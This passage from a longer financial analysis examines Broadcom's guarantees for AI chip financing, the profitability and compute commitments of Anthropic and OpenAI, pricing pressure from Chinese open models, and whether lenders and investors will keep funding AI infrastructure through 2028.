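By the most obvious measure, Broadcom has taken a bigger risk than Lucent did. Its guarantees are more than twice as large relative to its revenue, and they all depend on one customer. Lucent had spread its loans across many companies, but this helped less than expected because so many failed at the same time.

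This measure is imperfect because Broadcom's revenue is growing quickly and much of the guaranteed equipment will not arrive until 2027. If total revenue in fiscal 2027 rises by as much as the AI forecast implies, the same guarantees will equal about 45% of it, still well above Lucent's level.

One good reply from Broadcom's defenders is that its collateral is more useful than the telecom equipment behind Lucent's loans. Much of that equipment was built into networks that nobody else wanted, while a lender can lease AI chips to a different lab. The argument is strong while compute is scarce, and Tan expects the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030. But telecom capacity also looked scarce when Lucent was lending, and Anthropic's lenders need the chips to keep their value for up to five years.

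Another reply is that Anthropic has already set aside cash, a protection WinStar's lenders lacked. How much this helps is hard to judge without knowing the amount. A deposit of $1 billion would cover about two weeks of payments on the $125.2 billion lease, while $10 billion would cover nearly five months.

Broadcom can afford much larger losses than Lucent could. Lucent was spending more cash than it brought in even before its customers failed, and rating agencies cut its debt below investment grade in 2001. If Broadcom had to pay the full $72.5 billion and recovered nothing from the chips, the loss would equal about 16 months of free cash flow at its recent rate. Broadcom also has large debts, on which it paid $776 million of interest in the quarter to May, but it can comfortably afford them at present.

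This reply is convincing for the two deals Broadcom has completed, but it would be less so if Broadcom backed every purchase on the same terms. 龙 estimated that the platform's 20-gigawatt goal would require hundreds of billions of dollars. If it cost $300 billion and Broadcom supported 69% of that, as in October, its guarantees would total about $207 billion, nearly four years of free cash flow at the current rate. To keep its guarantees smaller, Broadcom would have to persuade lenders to accept more of the labs' risk, or the labs would have to earn enough to need less support.

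## Whether AI labs can earn enough to pay for their chips

Anthropic roughly broke even in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030. Hock Tan's point that revenue growth does not yet show profitability is right about OpenAI, but less so about Anthropic, which already makes a profit on some measures. However, Anthropic has agreed to buy so much computing that its revenue must keep growing quickly for another year to pay for it without drawing on its cash and credit.

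### How a lab can profit from each answer and still lose money

A lab pays for computing both to train its models and to run them, which is called inference. Inference costs rise with use because every answer takes chip time. Training costs come before a model earns anything and don't depend on how many people use it. A lab can charge five times what its answers cost to produce and still lose money if it spends more than the difference on training its next model and other expenses.

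The table uses invented figures to show the accounts of an imaginary lab that doubles its sales in a year. The lab sells some of its services through partners, mainly cloud companies, which keep part of the price.

| | First year | Second year, if training costs double | Second year, if training costs stay level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| Inference | −$20 | −$40 | −$40 |
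| Partners' share of revenue | −$15 | −$30 | −$30 |
| Staff and other costs | −$25 | −$50 | −$50 |
| Training | −$60 | −$120 | −$60 |
| Result | −$20 | −$40 | +$20 |

The lab keeps 80 cents of every dollar of sales after paying for inference in all three columns. Its sales double in both versions of the second year, but in one its loss also doubles, while in the other it makes a profit. Revenue growth cannot show which outcome a lab is heading for, which is what Tan said about OpenAI.

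A lab could limit its training budget to reach the figures in the right-hand column, but customers might leave if a rival then released a better model. If a model earns money for years, training it is like building a factory. If it is out of date within months, training is closer to a running cost, and a profit figure that excludes it means little.

### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's results for 2025 resemble the middle column. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion to $13.1 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). But its costs were $34 billion, leaving an operating loss of $20.9 billion.

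Reports of OpenAI's total loss differ. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) put it at about $38.5 billion, while Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gave a net loss of $60.4 billion. The operating loss is a better guide to the business because a net loss also includes items such as interest and changes in the value of debt. Cape Fear Advisors also calculated that close to half of the $34 billion in spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing and one of its investors.

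OpenAI expected to spend more than $25 billion on training in 2026, which is probably over half of its revenue for the year because its sales were lower in the earlier months. It is not expected to make a profit before 2030, according to a Fast Company report that Osmonbekov cites. Broadcom's forecasts run to October 2028, so OpenAI will probably need outside money throughout that period.

OpenAI expected to spend about $278 billion more than it brings in from 2026 to 2030, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026). That averages about $56 billion a year, compared with $8.5 billion in 2025.

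OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and its results for the quarter were running nearly 20% below its internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). This implies that OpenAI had projected about $62 billion. If revenue stayed $12 billion a year below plan from 2027 to 2030 and costs did not change, OpenAI would need about $48 billion more.

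*OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that consumers and businesses both spent less than OpenAI expected in October and November. The *Journal*'s sources mainly blamed the weak debut of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model. Two slow months may not be a trend, since OpenAI's sales growth sped up in the third quarter. A better model could win customers back, but OpenAI would have to spend more on training.

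### Anthropic's profits and losses

Anthropic has published much fuller accounts in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Its revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, but its operating costs grew by 65%, to $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Tan's point therefore also applied to Anthropic that quarter.

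*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave two main reasons for the loss. The company spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. It also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. If the short-term computing had cost a third less, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion.

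Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and had underestimated how much it would need, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). Paying extra for chips in a hurry is better than paying for idle ones. Having to pay extra also helps explain why the company has since signed such large long-term contracts.

Anthropic looks highly profitable or deeply unprofitable depending on the measure.

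| Measure | Latest figure | What to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin before training and partner payments | Above 80% | Leaves out two of the largest costs |
| Adjusted operating income | $2.5bn in the third quarter | Leaves out share-based pay and donations |
| Operating income | −$567m in the third quarter | Includes the $2.0bn donation charge |
| Net income | −$23.3bn in the third quarter | Mostly a change in the value of convertible notes |
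| Cash flow from operations | $3.9bn in the first half | Leaves out spending on buildings and equipment |

The margin above 80% comes from a *Financial Times* report that Deutscher cited in October. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gave a figure of 85% after Anthropic filed its prospectus. A margin this high is good evidence that Anthropic does not sell its answers below cost, as AI labs are often suspected of doing, but it does not show that the company can also afford to train its models.

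*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the prospectus that compute and infrastructure took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, down from about 200% a year earlier. If serving paying customers took less than 20% of revenue, at least 35% went on training and other computing that customers did not pay for directly. Before the accounts were public, PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. That is close to the 45% of first-half revenue left after all compute is subtracted, so much of the gap between PitchBook's estimate and the 85% figure may come from how each measure treats training.

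Anthropic's adjusted operating income was positive in both the second and third quarters, as the press had predicted. It rose by about $300 million in the third quarter, but fell from 19% of revenue to 15%. Leaving out the donation charge is reasonable, because it used no cash and may not recur. Share-based pay is harder to ignore, because Anthropic might have to pay more in cash if employees no longer wanted its shares. Judging by the gap between the two operating figures, share-based pay came to about $1.1 billion in the quarter.

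Anthropic's net loss is the least useful of these measures for judging whether it can pay for chips. When investors value the company more highly, its convertible notes rise in value, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. That increase accounted for $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

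### The two labs compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | About $50bn at the end of November | About $68bn, based on the third quarter |
| Latest growth | Almost none from September to November | 47% in the third quarter |
| Latest operating result available | $20.9bn loss in 2025 | $567m loss in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Cash | Used $8.5bn in 2025 | Operations brought in $3.9bn in the first half of 2026 |
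| When it expects a profit | 2030 at the earliest | No date, and it expects losses to continue |

The table probably exaggerates how far apart the labs are, because the operating results cover different periods and companies growing this fast can change a lot in a year. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's own operating loss was $2.1 billion on revenue of $1.2 billion.

The labs also count revenue differently. When a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud partner, OpenAI counts only its own share, about 20 cents, while Anthropic counts the whole $1, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. This matters because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

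Suppose two labs each sell $10 billion of services, half of it through partners. Anthropic's method would give revenue of $10 billion, and OpenAI's would give $6 billion. Anthropic then subtracts the partners' share as a cost, so the choice of method changes revenue and margins but not profit.

The $68 billion that newspapers reported for OpenAI in September apparently included its partners' revenue. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic had about the same sales at the end of the third quarter when measured the same way. Anthropic leads more clearly in growth and profit than in sales.

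Annualized revenue can still be a good guide to sales. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converted an earlier annualized figure of $65 billion to about $5.4 billion a month. Anthropic's accounts later showed an average of $5.7 billion a month for the third quarter. Tan pointed out the measure's main weakness, which is that it leaves out every cost.

### Revenue against chip and lease commitments

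By 10 November, Anthropic had agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is 13 times its annualized revenue, but the payments are spread over almost 20 years. A few weeks earlier, Google and Broadcom leases had made up nearly a third of the total.

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity even if it doesn't use it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays only as they deliver the capacity, so if a data centre opens late, Anthropic's payments for it start late too. But it must still pay if the data centre opens on time and customers do not come.

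How fast Anthropic's revenue must grow to cover these bills depends on when they come due. It expects bills of $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The estimates below assume that the $451.6 billion includes the $70.7 billion. They also assume that Anthropic can afford to spend 55% of its revenue on these commitments, the share it spent on computing in the first half of 2026, when its adjusted operating margin was about 10%.

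| Period | Commitments | Revenue needed | Average growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $129bn | 27% a quarter |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381bn | $213bn a year | 2.5% a quarter |

Most of the growth has to come in the first year. The required 27% a quarter is well below the 47% Anthropic achieved in the third quarter, but that was down from 144% the quarter before, and after another fall of that size it would have to draw on its reserves. After September 2027, it could grow much more slowly and still pay for what it has already ordered. But if it keeps growing, it will probably sign more contracts, which would raise the revenue it needs.

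Williams (2026) broadly agrees in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. After reading the whole prospectus, Williams concluded that Anthropic's annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Williams thought Anthropic would easily manage this if its revenue kept growing exponentially, and considered the slower third quarter the biggest open question about its finances.

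Anthropic could pay its computing bills until about spring 2029 even if its revenue stopped growing. At its third-quarter pace, revenue would be $68 billion a year. Costs other than computing, share-based pay and donations took about 35% of revenue in the first half. At that rate, about $44 billion a year would be left for computing, compared with bills of $71 billion in the first year and an average of $117 billion a year after that. Anthropic could cover the difference with the $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit it had at the end of September.

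This rough estimate leaves out interest and new fundraising, and assumes lenders would still provide the credit. Interest on Broadcom's notes would not use cash at first, because the 9% a year is added to the debt (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

Broadcom's forecasts end before spring 2029, so Anthropic could probably honour its existing contracts throughout the forecast period even without any growth. But it would have little reason to take the further 10 gigawatts that Tan expects it to deploy in 2028. Broadcom has not announced an order for that capacity. Slow growth would therefore threaten Broadcom's fiscal 2028 forecast long before it made Anthropic insolvent.

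Anthropic also needs less revenue to pay for its chips than to justify its valuation. PitchBook calculated that a valuation of $965 billion required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, while the commitments require an average of about $213 billion a year before then. Anthropic could therefore pay Broadcom in full and still disappoint its shareholders, which supports the view that Tan was warning about investors' expectations rather than demand for chips.

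OpenAI's needs are harder to calculate, because its prospectus is still confidential. Under Tan's plan, OpenAI would take about 6.3 gigawatts of Broadcom's chips over 2027 and 2028. At Rasgon's price of about $11.5 billion per gigawatt, this hardware would cost about $72 billion. If OpenAI leased it over five years, as Anthropic does, it would pay about $14.5 billion a year before interest.

OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 29% to cover those payments, even if every extra dollar went towards them. At $20 billion per gigawatt, the low end of Tan's range, it would have to grow by 50%. Neither figure includes buildings, electricity or the Nvidia chips that OpenAI also uses. Growth like that is not unusual for an AI lab, and OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025. But OpenAI was losing money before it took on these payments, and its revenue had stopped growing in the autumn.

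### How much of the revenue comes from trials

Tan's arcade comparison depends on his view that pilot projects provide a sizable part of the labs' business revenue. Neither lab appears to publish this figure, so the evidence is indirect.

The best evidence against him is how much Anthropic's existing customers have increased their spending. Its net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, according to Rijo. This measure usually compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, counting those who left as paying nothing. On that definition, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much.

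Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times as high as a year earlier. If the retention figure covers all customers, those who were already paying a year ago provided roughly three-quarters of that revenue. Some pilots last longer than a year or lead to larger pilots, so some of these customers' spending may still be experimental. But Anthropic would struggle to reach 900% retention if most customers tried its models briefly and gave up.

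Many customers also spend more than a trial would normally cost. About 250 had each spent more than $10 million over the previous 12 months, and more than 1,900 had each spent over $1 million.

Customers can spend heavily on AI without getting their money's worth. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion. Some of them may be software companies that build Claude into products they sell. If the people using those products are only experimenting, each software company would still appear in Anthropic's accounts as a large and growing customer.

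Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic remains bound by its computing contracts. Anthropic estimated that another 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. It would lose that income if it enforced the policies fully.

### What companies get for their money

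Surveys from 2026 give Tan more support. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. Forty percent of the companies said their cost savings were low. In the McKinsey survey that Nusca cited, most respondents said AI had made them more productive, but far fewer said it had added to their organisation's earnings.

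The two surveys are compatible. An employee may finish a report in half the time, but the employer gains nothing unless it cuts costs or the employee uses the spare time for something valuable. Both surveys relied on what companies said about themselves. A stronger study would give AI to some teams and not others, then compare their costs and output.

Surveys like these can also mislead about how safe the labs' revenue is. They usually count each company once, but the labs earn much of their money from a few very large customers. One satisfied customer that spends $100 million a year would matter more to Anthropic than hundreds of disappointed ones that each spend $50,000. The surveys still matter for future growth, because the labs need many smaller companies to become large customers.

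Some companies have responded to high costs by using less AI. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reported that some organisations had already pulled back from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because of its cost. Accenture has limited its employees' spending on AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called companies' concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

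Those complaints had not stopped overall spending from rising. Axios reported the Bain survey and Altman's comment at the start of June, and Anthropic's revenue then grew by 47% between the second and third quarters. OpenAI's results in October and November fit Tan's argument better, since its business customers spent less than it expected. But if those customers preferred a rival's model, they may have moved their spending to another lab, possibly one that also uses Broadcom's chips.

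Tan's arcade comparison therefore seems fair for many companies but weak as a description of the labs' overall revenue. At least at Anthropic, a large group of customers has kept paying and increased its spending. It is less certain whether those customers earn enough from AI to keep doing so, and without rapid growth Anthropic would have to pay some of its 2027 bills from its cash and credit.

### Cheaper open models from China

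The labs may also have to cut their prices to compete with the cheaper Chinese models that Lip-Bu Tan mentioned in Singapore. 龙 wrote in *英特尔和博通CEO同日警告* that such models challenged the industry's assumption that the most expensive systems would dominate.

These models are a particular threat because many of them are open, so other companies can download and run them. A company that hosts an open model does not have to recover the cost of training it, so it can charge little more than the cost of inference and still make a profit. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot match that price for long, because their prices must also cover training.

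The imaginary lab from earlier had revenue of $100 and lost $20 in its first year. If it cut prices by 20% and customers used its models as much as before, its revenue would fall to $80 and its payments to partners to $12. Inference, training and other costs would stay the same, so its loss would grow from $20 to $37. To get back to a loss of $20, it would have to sell about 35% more.

So far the effect on Anthropic has been much smaller. Contract discounts and lower prices on new models reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or around 5% of second-quarter revenue. Nolan suggested that competitors' price cuts may have caused this, but American rivals cut prices too, so it is impossible to say how much Chinese models contributed. New models can also be cheaper to run, in which case a lab can charge less without making less profit on each answer.

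Anthropic and OpenAI are safest where mistakes are expensive or the work is difficult, because customers have good reason to pay for the best model. They are more exposed on routine tasks such as summarising documents, where a customer may not notice the difference between the best model and a weaker one. As open models improve, more tasks become exposed in this way. In December the Chinese company MiniMax released M4, a large open model that can work with up to a million tokens of text at once, EconoTimes reported. MiniMax optimised it for systems built on Huawei and Alibaba chips, so Broadcom may gain little from some of the work that moves to it.

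A lab can survive lower prices if use grows fast enough. Without the $600 million of cuts and discounts, Anthropic's revenue would have grown by about 52% in the third quarter. That growth would more than make up for a 20% price cut if Anthropic's costs were like the imaginary lab's. OpenAI's revenue hardly grew in October and November, so a similar cut then would probably have increased its losses.

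## Whether investors will keep supplying the capital

In early December 2026, investors were still putting very large sums into AI companies, but lenders had become harder to persuade than shareholders. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion by selling shares in November. A month earlier, some banks had considered pulling out of a loan for its chips, even though Broadcom was backing the loan. Hock Tan's claim that capital "might be the biggest constraint" on AI is more convincing for the debt the labs will need in 2028 than for the money they have raised so far.

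### How a shortage of money differs from a shortage of chips

Tan expected shortages of memory, wafers and electricity to ease as companies built more factories and power plants. Manufacturers have good reason to expand when prices are high and they can sell everything they make. Once a factory opens, it usually keeps producing for years, even if its owner regrets the investment.

Lenders can refuse to make new loans as soon as they change their minds. Shareholders can sell just as quickly, but their sales do not take money out of the company. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, pointed out that trades between investors after Anthropic's listing did not change what the company had raised. A lower share price hurts later, when the company has to issue more shares to raise the same amount. Lenders also cannot easily withdraw money they have promised by contract, so the main danger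 is to unsigned deals.

A higher interest rate attracts some lenders, but it also increases what the borrower owes and makes default more likely. Beyond some point, lenders may refuse to lend even at a higher rate, which economists call credit rationing.

The hardware shortage also makes lending easier because it supports the chips' resale value. Lenders may therefore ask for more protection as the shortage nears its end.

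Investors can start supplying capital again much faster than a manufacturer can build a factory. In October they turned down the Australian data centre company Firmus at its asking price, and less than six weeks later they bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares.

### What a higher interest rate adds to the cost of a gigawatt

The June deal for Anthropic's chips, $35 billion for just over 1 gigawatt, provides realistic figures for a calculation. Most of its debt paid 5.75% interest, and the part that Broadcom did not back paid 8.5%.

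Suppose a special-purpose vehicle borrows the full $35 billion for one gigawatt and the lab repays it through five equal yearly payments. If r is the interest rate, each payment is:

$35 billion × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−5)

At 5.75% this comes to $8.25 billion a year, and at 8.5% to $8.88 billion, which is about $630 million, or 8%, more. The table also shows a smaller rate rise and a loan the lab has to repay in three years.

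| Terms of the loan | Yearly payment for one gigawatt | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5.75% over five years | $8.25bn | None |
| 6.75% over five years | $8.48bn | 3% |
| 8.5% over five years | $8.88bn | 8% |
| 5.75% over three years | $13.03bn | 58% |

An extra $630 million per gigawatt would come to about $9.4 billion a year on the 15 gigawatts that Tan expects Anthropic to add in 2027 and 2028. A lab whose revenue is growing quickly could probably afford that. Most of each payment repays principal, so the interest rate matters less than it would on a 30-year mortgage.

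A shorter loan would hurt the lab far more. Lenders might insist on one if they thought the chips would soon be outdated, and the lab would then have to earn back the cost in three years.

Delays also cost more when interest rates are high. Stenlund (2026) wrote in *Vd:ar pekar ut en möjlig flaskhals i AI-boomen* that higher rates could be a particular problem for projects that pay off years after the investment. If the chips in this example waited a year for a finished building, that year's interest would be about $2 billion at 5.75% and $3 billion at 8.5%, before the lab had earned anything from them.

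### Signs that money is getting harder to raise

Firmus withdrew its listing three days before Tan spoke. Osmonbekov took this as a sign that investors were questioning how much money AI infrastructure companies wanted, but added that demand for computing was not necessarily weakening. One failed listing is weak evidence, and investors might have bought the shares at a lower price.

The debt market gives better evidence. By late October 2026, companies worldwide had raised more than $455 billion in AI-related financing that year, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 董's *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资*. But asset managers were becoming less willing to add to their holdings.

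Investors' reluctance affects banks, which usually plan to sell them much of a large loan. Until a bank sells its old loans, it has less room to make new ones. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some banks had sold AI loans at a discount to free up room, while others had kept them and so could lend less.

Morgan Stanley struggled to sell a much smaller deal, according to debt fund managers who spoke to the *Journal*. The deal was about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data centre run by Lambda, which rents out AI computing. The bank roughly doubled the yield it was offering and still found few buyers. This looks like credit rationing, although investors may have doubted that particular project.

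The *Journal* also reported that Apollo had not finished selling other investors the debt from Broadcom's June deal. An Apollo spokesperson said the firm had sold all of it.

Large technology companies are using more of their own cash too. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, according to its annual results. Osmonbekov wrote that some analysts expect growth in AI capital spending to slow in 2027.

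As a result, companies that can afford their own chips have also been raising outside money. 张 listed several examples from around the time of the June deal. Google's parent, Alphabet, planned to raise $85 billion by selling shares. Amazon borrowed about 14 billion Canadian dollars in the Canadian bond market, and Meta used a special-purpose vehicle to raise $27.3 billion for a data centre in Louisiana. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore competing for money with much safer borrowers, though this fundraising doesn't mean that Google or Meta will struggle to pay Broadcom.

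If those companies cut their spending, they would leave more money for the labs. But Google and Amazon also invest in Anthropic, so a cut could reduce one of its funding sources.

### The queue of borrowers

Other companies want to borrow for chips at the same time. 龙 reports in *博通拟为OpenAI筹集300亿美元债务融资* that Oracle, which rents out data centres to AI companies, was in talks with Apollo and Goldman Sachs in early October. SpaceX was seeking $40 billion to buy Nvidia chips and did not expect to complete the deal until 2027. It had raised $75 billion from its stock market listing in June.

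Broadcom's plans would add far more. Its platform with Apollo and Blackstone is supposed to finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028, which 张 estimated could mean as much as $700 billion of chip purchases. That is about $35 billion per gigawatt, the same price as in the June deal. Broadcom's two deals for Anthropic have raised $98 billion, or 14% of the $700 billion.

Broadcom and its partners would have to raise the remaining $600 billion or so in a little over two years. That is more than all the AI financing Bloomberg counted in the first ten months of 2026. The amount would be smaller if Stacy Rasgon's estimate of $11 billion to $12 billion of Broadcom revenue per gigawatt is right, but someone would still have to pay for the rest of the equipment.

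Investors may have room for more debt. In June, Morgan Stanley forecast that capital markets would provide about $400 billion for AI in the United States, rising to more than $1 trillion by 2028. It expected companies to need about $1.8 trillion for capital spending over two years. Morgan Stanley arranges many of these deals, so it benefits if investors see them as normal. The forecast also depends on investors more than doubling the amount they provide, and Tan was unsure they would.

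### What Tan said about the $63 billion deal

Tan sounded much more confident two weeks after the Singapore panel. On 26 October, the banks and Blackstone announced $63 billion of financing for Anthropic's chips. In the release published by Broadcom, Tan said the need for AI compute was growing "at an extraordinary pace" and that the deal "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth".

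The *Journal* reported that the deal had nearly fallen apart shortly before. Some banks thought they were being paid too little for the risk, because interest rates had risen and the AI market had become more dangerous. Tan spent the last weekend negotiating with bank executives and persuaded the banks to stay by agreeing to a higher interest rate on the loans and a stronger promise to cover losses.

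Tan's two statements can both be true. Capital can limit AI's growth over several years even if one large borrower can still get it on the right terms. In Singapore he was speaking about the whole industry. The release was about a single deal that Broadcom wanted to promote, and companies rarely mention in such announcements that the money was hard to raise.

Tan also said the deal showed that Broadcom was "uniquely positioned to enable" the growth, which suggests that the capital was available partly because of Broadcom. Bloomberg reported that Broadcom had promised to back the safer, first-lien debt, on terms described in a filing. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom has to pay the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount and what the equipment sells for. Broadcom thought it was unlikely to have to pay.

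The second-lien debt is the best available evidence of what lenders would do without Broadcom's guarantee. Blackstone committed $9 billion to it, 14% of the whole deal, with no support from Broadcom. Some investors will thus take on Anthropic's credit risk even when the banks are repaid first. Banks might also have provided some of the safer debt without a guarantee, but they would probably have charged more or lent less.

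Some banks hesitated even with Broadcom's support. They were worried about rising rates and already had too many AI loans to sell, and a guarantee from Broadcom solves neither problem. Doubts about Anthropic alone do not explain their hesitation well, because Broadcom has a good credit rating.

张 cited a *Financial Times* report that some of the investors bidding for the June debt could not see Anthropic's accounts before it applied to list its shares. Tan's "no clue" complaint could apply to them too, although those who bought the safer notes could rely on Broadcom's promise. Anthropic's prospectus has since given lenders much more information.

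### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's listing in November is stronger evidence that capital is available, because Broadcom did not guarantee the shares. Anthropic sold them at $83, above its proposed range of $70 to $78, according to Cape Fear Advisors. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that this valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The initial sale of $81.3 billion was a record, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

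The banks handling the sale then used their option to buy more shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 1.127 billion shares in the public offering for $93.5 billion. Seven of its suppliers (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC) bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after costs.

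The suppliers' $26 billion is weaker evidence about the wider market, because they gain if Anthropic can keep buying from them. Broadcom invested only about $1 billion of it, but now owns part of a customer that it also supplies and has agreed to lend to. Google invested about $10 billion, which halved the $20 billion in further financing that Anthropic could request from it, Zinner reported. Some of Google's money therefore arrived earlier than it might have, without adding to the total.

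That still leaves $93.5 billion from the public offering, which Anthropic raised when the stock market was weak. US share indexes fell to their lowest in seven months on 19 November, the first day of trading. But Anthropic closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

The share price closed at $88.91 on the second day, fell to about $82 the following week and was above $110 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). A rise of a third in a week is hard to explain by changes in the business. Part of it may have come from funds that had to buy the shares when Anthropic joined large-company indexes. Such swings fit Tan's casino comparison, but they have not reduced the amount Anthropic raised.

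The sale makes Anthropic's existing orders much safer. By a rough estimate, Anthropic could already have paid its computing bills until spring 2029 without any growth in revenue. The new money would extend that to late 2030, even after subtracting the $10 billion that Google no longer has to offer.

The $117 billion would not cover everything Tan expects Anthropic to buy. At the June price, it would buy a little over 3 gigawatts outright, compared with the 15 planned for 2027 and 2028. Anthropic will still need to lease or borrow, but having more cash and public accounts should make this easier.

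### OpenAI's fundraising

OpenAI needs outside money more urgently than Anthropic and has recently had less success raising it. In March it reported a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By December it had cut the valuation it wanted from private investors to $1.25 trillion, EconoTimes reported. That was still nearly 50% above the March valuation, so investors had become harder to convince but were still interested.

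According to the same article, OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, though the two companies' accounts differ. If the comparison uses Anthropic's third-quarter loss of $567 million, OpenAI lost about $13.6 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would take a little over two years to lose the equivalent of the whole March round, not counting any increase in spending for 2028.

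The table compares the main sums raised for the two labs in 2026 with what OpenAI is still seeking for its Broadcom chips.

| Purpose | Source of the money | Amount | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private investors | $122bn | Announced in March |
| Anthropic | Private investors | $65bn | Announced in May |
| Anthropic's chips | Mostly lenders | $35bn | Agreed in June |
| Anthropic's chips | Lenders | $63bn | Agreed in October |
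| Anthropic | Public offering and suppliers | $119.5bn | Completed in November |
| OpenAI's chips | Lenders, possibly with other investors | $30bn to over $50bn | Under discussion |

Investors in the labs provided about $307 billion, roughly three times as much as the two chip deals. They can make a large profit if a lab succeeds, which may be why they accept more risk. A lender gets back only the loan and the interest, however well the lab does, so it has more reason to worry about failure.

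This matters for Broadcom because its plan relies heavily on lenders. According to an October report, Broadcom and its partners expected a preliminary agreement on OpenAI's chips by the end of the year. A delay of a few months would probably do little harm to revenue in fiscal 2027, when Tan expects OpenAI to take 1.3 gigawatts. A delay would be more serious if talks were still going on when OpenAI had to order chips for the 5 gigawatts planned for 2028.

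### The next test of the debt market

The banks behind the $63 billion deal plan to sell about $21 billion of bonds to investors after Broadcom has delivered chips, possibly as early as the first quarter of 2027. Until then they carry the risk of rising interest rates, because they have promised to cap the rate on the loans. If investors demand a rate above the cap by then, the banks will have to sell at a loss or keep the debt, and keeping it would leave them less able to finance OpenAI, Oracle or SpaceX.

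A successful sale would show that bond investors still want AI debt with Broadcom's support. Whether they would lend as much without that support will stay uncertain until a lab tries to finance a purchase of this size on its own credit. Anthropic is now the more likely of the two labs to succeed at that.

Tan does not appear to have spoken publicly about the supply of capital since 26 October.
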